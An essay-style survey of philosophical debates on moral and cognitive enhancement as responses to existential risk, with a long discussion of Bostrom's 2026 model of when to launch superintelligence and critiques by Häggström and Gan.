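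Survival depends more on whether a particular weapon develops faster than the defences against it. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu described an Ebola vaccine that worked in monkeys only if given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators approved an Ebola vaccine for people in 2019. Supporters of differential technological development would speed up work on such defences rather than try to change human nature. Persson and Savulescu can answer that nobody will have a vaccine ready for every pathogen a malicious biologist might design.

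By 2012, Persson and Savulescu were also worried about the ordinary majority. Their book chapter *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* (2012) argues that voters in rich democracies won't accept the costs of protecting the climate because they care too little about strangers and later generations. Persson and Savulescu think human moral psychology evolved for small groups with simple tools. Scientific knowledge builds up across generations, but every child has to learn to be good from the beginning.

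Persson and Savulescu tend to treat climate change and the threat of mass killing by individuals as parts of a single predicament, but a treatment that helps with one could be useless against the other. A drug that made most people slightly more generous might be enough to get a carbon tax through a legislature, but it would do very little about the one person in ten million who wants everybody dead.

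### What the drugs do

The most promising candidate in the 2012 chapter is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding. In one experiment, Kosfeld and colleagues gave some participants an oxytocin nasal spray and others a placebo. Each "investor" then chose how much money to hand to a partner, who received three times that amount and decided how much to give back. Investors who had taken oxytocin handed over more. Zak and colleagues found that partners who saw they were trusted had higher oxytocin levels, and that those with higher levels returned more.

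De Dreu's team found a less attractive effect when they asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. Participants on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference to participants on the placebo. In a money game between groups, oxytocin increased trust within a group but made people less cooperative with outsiders when this protected their own side. Persson and Savulescu accept that oxytocin alone wouldn't cure racism or prevent genocide, and say people would also need to reason about why race doesn't matter.

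The chapter's other candidates are SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. In a study by Tse and Bond, people who took the SSRI citalopram divided money more fairly with another player. Crockett and colleagues lowered people's levels of tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin, and found that these people rejected more unfair offers. The change might have sharpened their sense of fairness or made them more irritable. If it sharpened their sense of fairness, SSRIs could dull that sense and make people easier to exploit, because they increase the serotonin available in the brain.

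The evidence for oxytocin has since weakened. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the economists behind the original investment experiment, repeated it with several hundred people in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020) and found no general effect on trust. Even the original results gave the argument little support, because sharing a few dollars with a stranger in a laboratory is weak evidence that someone would pay higher taxes for people in 2150 and no evidence that a terrorist would abandon a biological attack.

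Persson and Savulescu called moral bioenhancement "practically impossible at present" and accepted that it might arrive too late. They argued for research because the danger is grave and the field was tiny and only a few years old. They have some evidence that biology affects moral dispositions. Identical twins resemble each other closely in how they divide money and in which offers they accept, while fraternal twins don't. But a trait can be partly genetic without anyone knowing how to improve it.

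A working drug would still have to reach hundreds of millions of people. Persson and Savulescu think some treatment should begin in childhood, when dispositions are easier to shape. If every newborn were treated from today and voters were aged 18 to 80, treated people would make up half the electorate in about fifty years.

### Fenton's dilemma

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Elizabeth Fenton objects that this order is self-defeating. Biological moral enhancement needs major scientific advances, and cognitive enhancement would help scientists make them. Holding back cognitive enhancement therefore also holds back moral enhancement, but going ahead with it gives malicious people better science before anyone has made them less malicious.

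Fenton also thinks the 2008 paper understates what science can offer. Persson and Savulescu compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. She replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, not to those whose crops are failing or who have an incurable disease. Smarter scientists might also find a way to stop climate change, in which case refusing to enhance them would put survival at risk.

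In reply, Persson and Savulescu defended giving special weight to even a slight risk of a major catastrophe. This answers her complaint about the lottery better than it answers her point about climate, because giving survival special weight doesn't favour holding back if holding back is also dangerous.

*The current debate* judges that Persson and Savulescu's reply to Fenton was largely successful but never dealt with her claim that moral enhancement depends on cognitive enhancement. They came closer in their answer to Harris, where they say it would hardly be coherent to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since it may be necessary for finding moral enhancement in time. They ask why humanity can't have both, with some of the faster science directed towards moral enhancement. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the strict order that made their argument striking, because moral enhancement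 becomes a research priority and cognitive enhancement no longer has to wait for it.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, try to partly preserve Persson and Savulescu's order by limiting who gets cognitive enhancement first. They would initially offer it, under regulation, to scientists working on moral enhancement. Once those scientists had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, members of the public who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept both.

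The plan looks good even on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose 1,000 scientists take the drugs, each gains the means to destroy humanity as a result, and one person in ten million would use it in a given year. That adds 0.01% a year to the risk of extinction, or 0.2% over twenty years. If the scientists' work brings forward by ten years a treatment that removes a background risk of 0.1% a year, it lowers the total risk by about one percentage point. The plan fails if the drugs leak to the public, or if the scientists publish findings that malicious people can use. Gordon and Ragonese also have to accept slower progress in every other field, including medicine, until the first stage is over.

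### Freedom and reasoning

Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement could take away the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. If a drug closed that gap, people would behave well because they had to, and he sees no virtue in that.

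Persson and Savulescu reply that a thoroughly decent person finds it psychologically impossible to do certain things, and nobody thinks she is less free than a thief. A treatment would give others the motives she already has. If causes fully determine human choices, the treatment changes those causes. If they don't, the treatment can't be completely effective, because people will still be able to choose badly.

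In the 2012 chapter they add an example based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. A mechanism in someone's brain would force her to choose rightly if she began to choose wrongly, but she chooses rightly for her own reasons and it never switches on. She seems to deserve praise even though she couldn't have done otherwise. The example is a weak defence of moral enhancement by drugs, because a drug that works is one of the actual causes of the choice, so the comparison with the decent person is the better defence.

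It also weakens their argument about survival, because the more a treatment leaves people free to ignore it, the less it protects humanity from the rare person who does. Persson and Savulescu have described a computer that would protect humanity better, the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and blocks those that would lead to atrocities. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) argues that the machine would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the loss of the rest. But *Enharrisment* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) accepts that the machine undermines freedom and says that it is therefore not a moral enhancement. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) observes that the 2008 paper didn't stress the difference between ensuring that people act better and giving them more motivation to.

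Harris says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, and hopes he would have the courage to make that choice. He is entitled to make it for himself, but if one man uses his freedom to release a plague that kills everyone else, they lose their freedom too.

Harris also thinks better reasoning is the most reliable moral enhancement people have. Racists usually hold false beliefs about other groups, and he credits education, law and public disapproval with greatly reducing racism in the past century. He worries that a drug meant to weaken bad emotions would also weaken good ones, such as a proper aversion to a torturer. And he points out that a careless or incompetent scientist could cause a disaster without ill will.

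Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is sufficient. They reply to the point about reasoning that people often fail to do what they know they should, as when smokers know they should quit but don't. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that the rise in IQ scores, about three points a decade in the twentieth century, helps explain the decline of violence. Persson and Savulescu allow that reason may even have been the main cause of that decline. But they think reason must be combined with some sympathy, since a purely self-interested traveller could have reason to rob an injured stranger.

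If Pinker is right, though, cognitive enhancement might make the average person less violent while making a few violent people more capable. The net effect on existential risk would depend on how many such people there were and how much more damage they could do, and nobody in this debate has measured either.

### Whether the two can come apart

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that anyone can coherently aim at one kind of enhancement without the other. They define cognitive enhancement as whatever aims at a flourishing mind, which takes more than knowing facts. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. His intellectual life is going badly because he lacks wisdom, which includes knowing how to live well. Carter and Gordon also count wisdom as a moral good, so they think genuine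 cognitive enhancement is less risky than it seems. They also argue that moral flourishing requires good reasoning.

This is a plausible account of what it is to think well, but the danger in the 2008 argument comes from added capability, whether or not that capability counts as cognitive enhancement. A pill that only improved memory might not count in Carter and Gordon's sense, yet it could still help a terrorist learn virology.

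Persson and Savulescu's argument does count against sorting treatments into moral and cognitive ones. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports that they would assess possible enhancements without relying on that distinction. A treatment that made people more patient, for example, could help them plan a crime and also make them care more about the next century, so a regulator would have to examine how it affected behaviour.

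### Who would volunteer

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu say there are strong reasons to make safe moral enhancement compulsory. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, think compulsion would destroy part of what makes survival worthwhile. They begin with a problem that Ord's plan also faces. Preventing catastrophe seems to require strong global surveillance and coordination, to find laboratories hidden in basements, for instance, and this could lead to a totalitarian state that better technology might make very hard to overthrow.

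They propose voluntary moral enhancement to avoid both extinction and tyranny. It should give people a longer view of the future and respect for one another's freedom. They compare the God Machine to a police machine, since someone would have to decide which thoughts it blocked, and deciding by democratic vote wouldn't make the machine liberal.

The people who most need the treatment have the least reason to take it. If 90% of the population volunteers and every would-be mass murderer is in the other 10%, the risk from malice hardly changes, and the basement laboratories still need watching. Voluntary enhancement would work much better for the climate problem, because a majority of willing voters would be enough. A more altruistic public might also pay for vaccines and inspections that protect it from people who refuse treatment.

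In *The duty to be morally enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue for a duty to develop and use safe, cost-effective means of making people more likely to do what they ought to do. A duty can exist without a law that enforces it. Rakić and Ćirković acknowledge that their opponents' recent writing doesn't call for compulsion, but complain that it doesn't reject compulsion either. The 2012 chapter raises the related problem that morally imperfect people would have to develop the treatments and decide how to use them.

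In *Moral Bioenhancement and Agential Risks* (2017), Torres argues that moral enhancement might reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agent while increasing the threat from others. A man who kills for money might stop if he cared more about his victims. But if someone believes that life contains more suffering than joy, and that the kindest act would be to end it painlessly, stronger compassion could lead him to act on that belief. A militant who thinks humanity is destroying the rest of nature might likewise become more determined if he cared more about animals.

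Persson and Savulescu could answer that such people reason badly, and that their proposal includes moral education as well as drugs. That answer helps if the mistake is easy to correct, but a careful pessimist may have an argument that philosophers find hard to refute, and self-interest or squeamishness may be what restrains him now. Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public, which is the opposite of what Rakić and Ćirković want.

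### Smarter people before smarter machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would put cognitive enhancement first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. They want an international halt to its development. One way to use the extra time would be to raise human intelligence, for example genetically, so that smarter researchers could work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Moral enhancement would do little to reduce this danger, because well-meaning engineers could still build something they couldn't control.

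The best-studied genetic method is embryo selection. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, uses their DNA to predict a trait, and implants the one with the highest score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred would gain about 19. These figures assume much better genetic predictions than clinics had. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the technology of the time would give an average gain of about 2.5 points.

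A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a whole generation gained 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 78 would have an IQ that high, roughly nine times as many. A gain of 2.5 points would increase the number by about 70%. But if only one birth in a hundred involved selection, even the larger gain would increase the number by less than a tenth.

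The children also have to grow up, so an embryo that parents choose this year won't be a trained researcher until about 2050. If everyone used selection from now on and researchers worked from 25 to 65, it would take about 45 years for half of all researchers to be people who were selected as embryos. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed repeated selection, in which scientists would turn the best embryos' cells into eggs and sperm and breed several generations in the laboratory. They estimated that five rounds could add at most 65 points. The technique didn't exist for humans when they wrote. If it took ten years to develop, the first people born that way would start research about 35 years from now. A treatment that worked in adults would avoid most of that delay, but nobody has one.

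Over 35 years, other existential risks of 0.1% a year would add up to about 3.4%. On survival alone, the halt is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than that. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain without the halt, so for them it would need to remove only a small part of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 2%, waiting would add more risk than smarter researchers could remove. Bostrom's 2026 argument also counts the people who would die during the wait.

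Persson and Savulescu's worry fully applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. The halt on AI development has to last for decades, and towards the end there might be nine times as many people brilliant enough to break it in secret or design a new plague. The plan therefore depends on inspectors or on the good character of the enhanced people. But if we followed Persson and Savulescu and delayed cognitive enhancement, and nobody stopped AI development, people no cleverer than today's might have to control a superintelligence before any moral treatment was ready.

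### Fuller's complaint

The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks transhumanists shouldn't reason this way. In an essay for the IEET, he calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who imagined how society might rebuild after a nuclear war and what it might improve. Fuller thinks a disaster that kills many people is much more likely than one that kills everybody, and that upheaval lets people pursue ideals that normal politics blocks. He also objects that Bostrom's scenarios leave out cyborgs, since a future without *Homo sapiens* might still be a human one if humans merge with their machines.

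Bostrom would probably agree with the last point, since he wants people to be able to become posthuman. But the argument from opportunity works only if somebody survives to take the opportunity. The nuclear war Kahn wrote about never happened, so the benefits that Fuller credits to preparing for it, such as the internet, came without its casualties. Fuller concedes that people who don't survive a radical transition might not share the survivors' approval of it.

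His picture of Bostrom as purely precautionary is also too simple. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord argued that uncertainty about the effects of cognitive enhancement counts in its favour, and that much of the opposition to it comes from an irrational preference for the status quo. Persson and Savulescu disagree because they think changes to complex systems are more likely to do harm than good. So Bostrom and Ord, two leading advocates of reducing existential risk, are more favourable to cognitive enhancement than Persson and Savulescu, who say humanity needs enhancing to survive.

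### Which enhancements would have to wait

All of these writers except Fuller and perhaps Harris could accept that survival comes first and still disagree about what to do next. Suppose the total existential risk over some period is 10%. Part of it comes from malice, and the rest comes from error, disease and other causes that cleverer people could guard against. Suppose also that a cognitive enhancement raises the risk from malice by half and cuts the remaining risk by a third.

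| Risk from malice | Other risk | Total before enhancement | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 4% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 6% | 4% | 10% | 11.7% |

The same treatment is a safety measure in the first row and a hazard in the last. Putting survival first would mean hurrying the treatment in one case and postponing it in the other, so we can't decide which to do until we estimate where the danger comes from. Moral enhancement needs the same assessment because, given De Dreu's results, oxytocin might make rival nations less willing to cooperate.

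Life extension is harder to place in this order than moral or cognitive enhancement. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that the danger of an immortal dictator counts against it. But Persson and Savulescu blame much of the present danger on people's indifference to the distant future, and someone who expected to be alive in 2300 would have a selfish reason to care what the world was like then.

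## Bostrom's 2026 argument: what delay costs people now alive

A treatment for ageing that arrives in 2070 cannot help someone who dies in 2060. Bostrom considered this problem at the end of "Astronomical Waste", asking whether someone with a person-affecting view should still put safety ahead of speed.

He first considers someone who holds this view and thinks nobody now alive will live to enjoy the resources of space. On her view, sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom puts that loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. She should therefore treat preventing extinction as very important, but not as outweighing everything else.

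The loss is much larger if some people alive today could live to share in that future. Bostrom thinks it unwise to put the chance of this below 1%, because forecasts about technology are so unreliable. If extra centuries of life and greater mental powers don't become less valuable as people gain more of them, even a 1% chance could be astronomically valuable. People can lose that chance through extinction or by dying of old age first, so someone with a person-affecting view has to balance safety against speed.

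More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out where that balance lies for one technology.

### Risky surgery

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He prefers to compare building one to a dangerous heart operation on a patient who will soon die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. He points out that everyone will also die if nobody builds a superintelligence, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that building one would kill everyone.

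The simplest version of his model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate of *m* a year, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so people could expect about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

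(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* has to be below about 97%.

The general formula also covers how good life is. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better when (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, or

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀).

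If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good. Most of the tolerance for risk therefore comes from assuming that medicine would defeat ageing.

Life expectancy alone is a poor guide to such gambles. People whose life expectancy had risen to 1,400 years could use the same inequality to justify another risk of almost 97% for a chance at 49,000 years. Anyone who took both gambles would have about one chance in 1,200 of surviving them. Bostrom told a forum reader that the simple model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

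### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, but 2.5% of people die during it. An immediate launch would have given them only an even chance of a long life, so their deaths are as bad as 1.25 points of extra risk, and waiting is clearly better. After nine years the risk is about 19%. Another year would lower it by about two points, and that year's deaths would roughly cancel out the gain.

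To state this exactly, let *g* be the fraction by which the risk falls each year, and let *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). From a starting risk of *p*₀, that takes

(1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or no time at all if the risk is already that low. The table gives some of the resulting delays.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
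|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 31 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner, but his formula gives about 31.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. At a starting risk of 50%, waiting isn't worthwhile unless the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year, because too many people die during the wait to justify the small gain in safety. If the risk falls by 90% a year, nearly all of it is gone in less than two years, and waiting longer adds little safety. The longest worthwhile wait, just under ten years, comes when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

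The constant death rate makes short delays look deadlier than they would be. At 2.5% a year, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. The actual rate is roughly 0.75%, or 62 million deaths a year among about 8.3 billion people, because most people are still far from old age. If the rate were 1% at the time of the decision, it would be best to wait until the risk fell to about 8% before launching, instead of 19%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the wait would be about 17 years instead of nine.

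### Discounting, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then discounts future years of life by 3% a year, which lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years with the same 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress. Discounting greatly reduces the value of distant centuries but has less effect on the next few decades, which people would lose if the launch went wrong. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. When the gap in quality is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

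But even if a successful launch would make life infinitely good, launching at once would be best only if the risk were below 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress. A better outcome makes dying during the wait a greater loss, but it also makes a failed launch a greater loss, so beyond a certain point it hardly affects the best time to launch.

Most people also value ten extra years more in a life of 30 years than in one of 1,390. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of years, adjusted for quality and discounted, to the power 0.74, a figure he bases on studies in health economics. This lengthens the wait in the same case from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The adjustment is mild, because without discounting or any gain in quality, someone with these preferences would still accept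 a 93% risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40.

People of different ages have conflicting interests, which the averages don't show. In the basic model with 10% yearly progress, a man in his late eighties who has a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is assumed to provide. A launch would not make her safer over the next few years, so she should prefer to wait.

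Many ethicists think benefits to the worst off should count for more, and Bostrom argues that this view favors a shorter wait before launch. People who are old, sick or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch, and many won't live to see a safer one. The old may not be worse off, though, since they have already had many years of life. Bostrom responds with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and Bostrom doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because of having lived fewer years.

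A related view is that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. Accepting this view would give priority to the young and lengthen the wait considerably. Bostrom thinks it mistakes the miseries of old age for a lack of value in living longer. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but if they won't give up more than a month for excellent health, they may also be unwilling to risk all their remaining time on a launch.

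### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore divides the time before launch into the years until AGI is available and a deliberate pause afterwards. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. During the pause, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that.

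If the risk starts at 50% in this scenario, it falls to about 39% by the time AGI arrives. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts the risk to about 20%. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch almost four years before AGI was otherwise due, at a risk of about 26%.

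How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whose lives count. People now alive would accept six more percentage points of risk to have superintelligence five years sooner. On the total view, which also counts future lives, that would be much too risky, since by Bostrom's 2003 calculation, reducing the risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

The advice to hurry towards AGI also depends on rapid safety progress early in the pause, which Bostrom expects but nobody has measured. A developer that hurried might find a rival so close behind that it would lose its lead if it paused for more than a few weeks. It would then have taken the risks of hurrying without getting the benefit of the pause.

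Bostrom would also let tests affect the launch date. Researchers would test the system each time its risk has fallen by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe would have a 30% chance of failing the test. If AGI is five years away and people don't know how risky it will be, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by two years because good results allow an earlier launch. The tests don't help if the people in charge ignore a failed one.

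Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A government might exempt military projects, so the work continues with less oversight. Chips might keep improving during the pause and make progress dangerously abrupt when it ends. Or the pause might become permanent, because the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, since it ends when a competitor catches up. That may also make it too short to do much good.

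A cure for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would make people less likely to die while waiting for superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom reckons that a 50-year wait would expose them to about as much risk of death as a ten-year wait does now. They could then take decades to make superintelligence safe. On his assumptions, one kind of radical enhancement would make it easier for people to accept a delay in developing a much more dangerous technology.

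### Consent and the wish that humanity continue

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He leaves out future generations and more exotic questions such as the moral status of digital minds. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he had planned to ask which timing would best reduce existential risk but might never do so. He is also less confident in that version about the main result, that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. He calls this "plausible" there, but "clear" in the version on his website.

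These qualifications didn't satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström, whose response, *Full speed ahead!*, calls them a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions readers will draw. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, when misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the rest is published. A forum reader similarly expected people to quote the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions. Bostrom admitted this was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying on message.

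Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everybody to agree would amount to a ban, but Häggström thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy highlights the omission, because a surgeon has to ask the patient, and this operation could kill billions of people who never agreed to it. Bostrom replied to a similar objection on the forum that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can inform the choice whoever makes it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer who should decide.

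A vote wouldn't remove the conflict. If 60% of people chose to launch, the other 40% would still face the risk, and if 60% chose to wait, some of the others would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die of old age, and a calculation of life expectancy leaves out that difference.

Average life expectancy can also rise when only a few people benefit. Suppose only one person in ten received the new medicine and the rest lived for another 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. By the same inequality, a launch would raise the average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

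Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of people a launch would kill. One forum reader concluded that the simple model would then justify killing 97% of humanity to let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that many people dislike such unequal results. The model also treats killing 97% of people as equivalent to a 97% chance of extinction, because average life expectancy is the same in both cases. But a surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, while a 97% chance of extinction would probably end human history, so anyone who cares at all about what comes afterwards has a reason to prefer the first disaster.

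Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. This objection partly fails, because the reasoning supports such a gamble only if it has at least a 3% chance of success. That rules out a medieval elixir with a 1% chance of working and a 99% chance of killing everyone, but it allows one with a 10% chance of working, even though everyone born since would then probably never have lived.

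The same reader compared the person-affecting stance to that of someone who would kill others to stay alive. The comparison is unfair because the stance gives every living person equal weight. Bostrom also said that he doesn't endorse the stance as a complete view, and that he was studying one part of ethics at a time.

A better objection is that living people have wishes that go beyond their own lives, including the wish that humanity continue. Häggström says he cares about future generations, a concern that Bostrom's model leaves out. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since an old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers. But such concerns can cancel out only among people now alive. They have no elderly relatives in the year 3000 to hurry for, so concern for people who live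 then can only favour a safer launch.

### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

All of Bostrom's delays depend on how quickly researchers can reduce the risk. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. In his model, an AI company uses its growing computing power to serve customers, make its systems more capable, and research safety. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a set time. Gan includes the deadline because a rival might catch up, so he doesn't count the deaths that concern Bostrom.

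In his main example, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if the company did no safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months with all the computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows 12 more, making 30 months in all. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate, or nobody can keep both promises.

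Gan proposes doing safety research first, then developing the system on the original schedule but with a later start. By then the company has more computing power, so it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share of that power and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

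By Bostrom's standard, this would be well worth doing. Even at his high death rate of 2.5% a year, a year's delay would raise a living person's chance of surviving to see a successful launch from 25% to about 90%. But Gan bases his scenario largely on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements, and the plan fails if safety research is too unproductive.

Gan also gives a reason to doubt that the best pause always comes at the end. Systems can be dangerous while a company is still developing them, and a late pause can't reduce the danger they posed before it. Bostrom's model leaves out this earlier danger because it simplifies the launch to a single moment. Where this danger exists, hurrying towards AGI is riskier than his figures suggest.

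### Whether possible people count

Bostrom's conclusions about speed depend heavily on leaving out people who might never exist. The usual defence of leaving them out is that nobody is deprived by not being born. If a couple decide against having a child, no child misses out. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this position as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, a living person who dies at 80 for lack of a cure has lost something, but the trillions who would never exist if humanity went extinct have not.

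On a strict person-affecting view, few people born in later centuries count, because a policy can make almost nobody better or worse off if their existence depends on it. Bostrom explained this dependence in a note to the 2003 paper. Any policy with large effects changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs. After a few generations, almost everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without the policy.

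This leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries toxic waste cheaply, and 300 years later it leaks and shortens many lives to 40 years. A safer policy would have led to different people being born, so the victims would not have been better off under it. If their lives are still worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that the cheap policy was not wrong, which most people find hard to accept.

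Some defenders therefore loosen the view. They say it is worse if the people of 2300 have bad lives than if other people have good lives in their place, even though no individual is worse off. On this version, the toxic waste is wrong, but an empty future is still no loss. Someone who held it would share MacAskill's concern about how good the future is, but would care about extinction only for the sake of people now alive.

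A second difficulty is that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to have a child who will only suffer, but few think there is a duty to have a happy one. It is hard to explain why creating the miserable child is wrong if creating people doesn't matter, or why only bad lives count if it does. The answer could be important for Bostrom's question because a launch might create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. A view that counted only their suffering could favour an even longer delay than the total view.

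Neutrality about creating people also makes it hard to compare outcomes. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a much better life. If adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, having no child seems as good as having the child with either life. The two lives would then have to be equally good, which they aren't. A defender of neutrality can say that having no child can't be ranked against the other options, but then it is unclear how to weigh new lives against anything else.

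The total view has well-known problems of its own. It implies that a world of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a well-being level of 1, is better than a world of ten billion people at a level of 100. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The total view can also require living people to give up almost everything for the sake of people who may never exist. Since both sides have serious problems, it is reasonable to be unsure which is right.

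### Giving possible people some weight

Bostrom ended the 2003 paper by saying that a mixed view might favour safety, a balance of safety and speed, or neither, depending on its components. An invented extension of his timing model can show how the mix matters. The risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and people die at 2.5% a year until the launch. This death rate includes an assumed 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would end.

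| Launch after | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| 20 years | 6% | 813 years | 92% |
| 38 years | 1% | 561 years | 95% |

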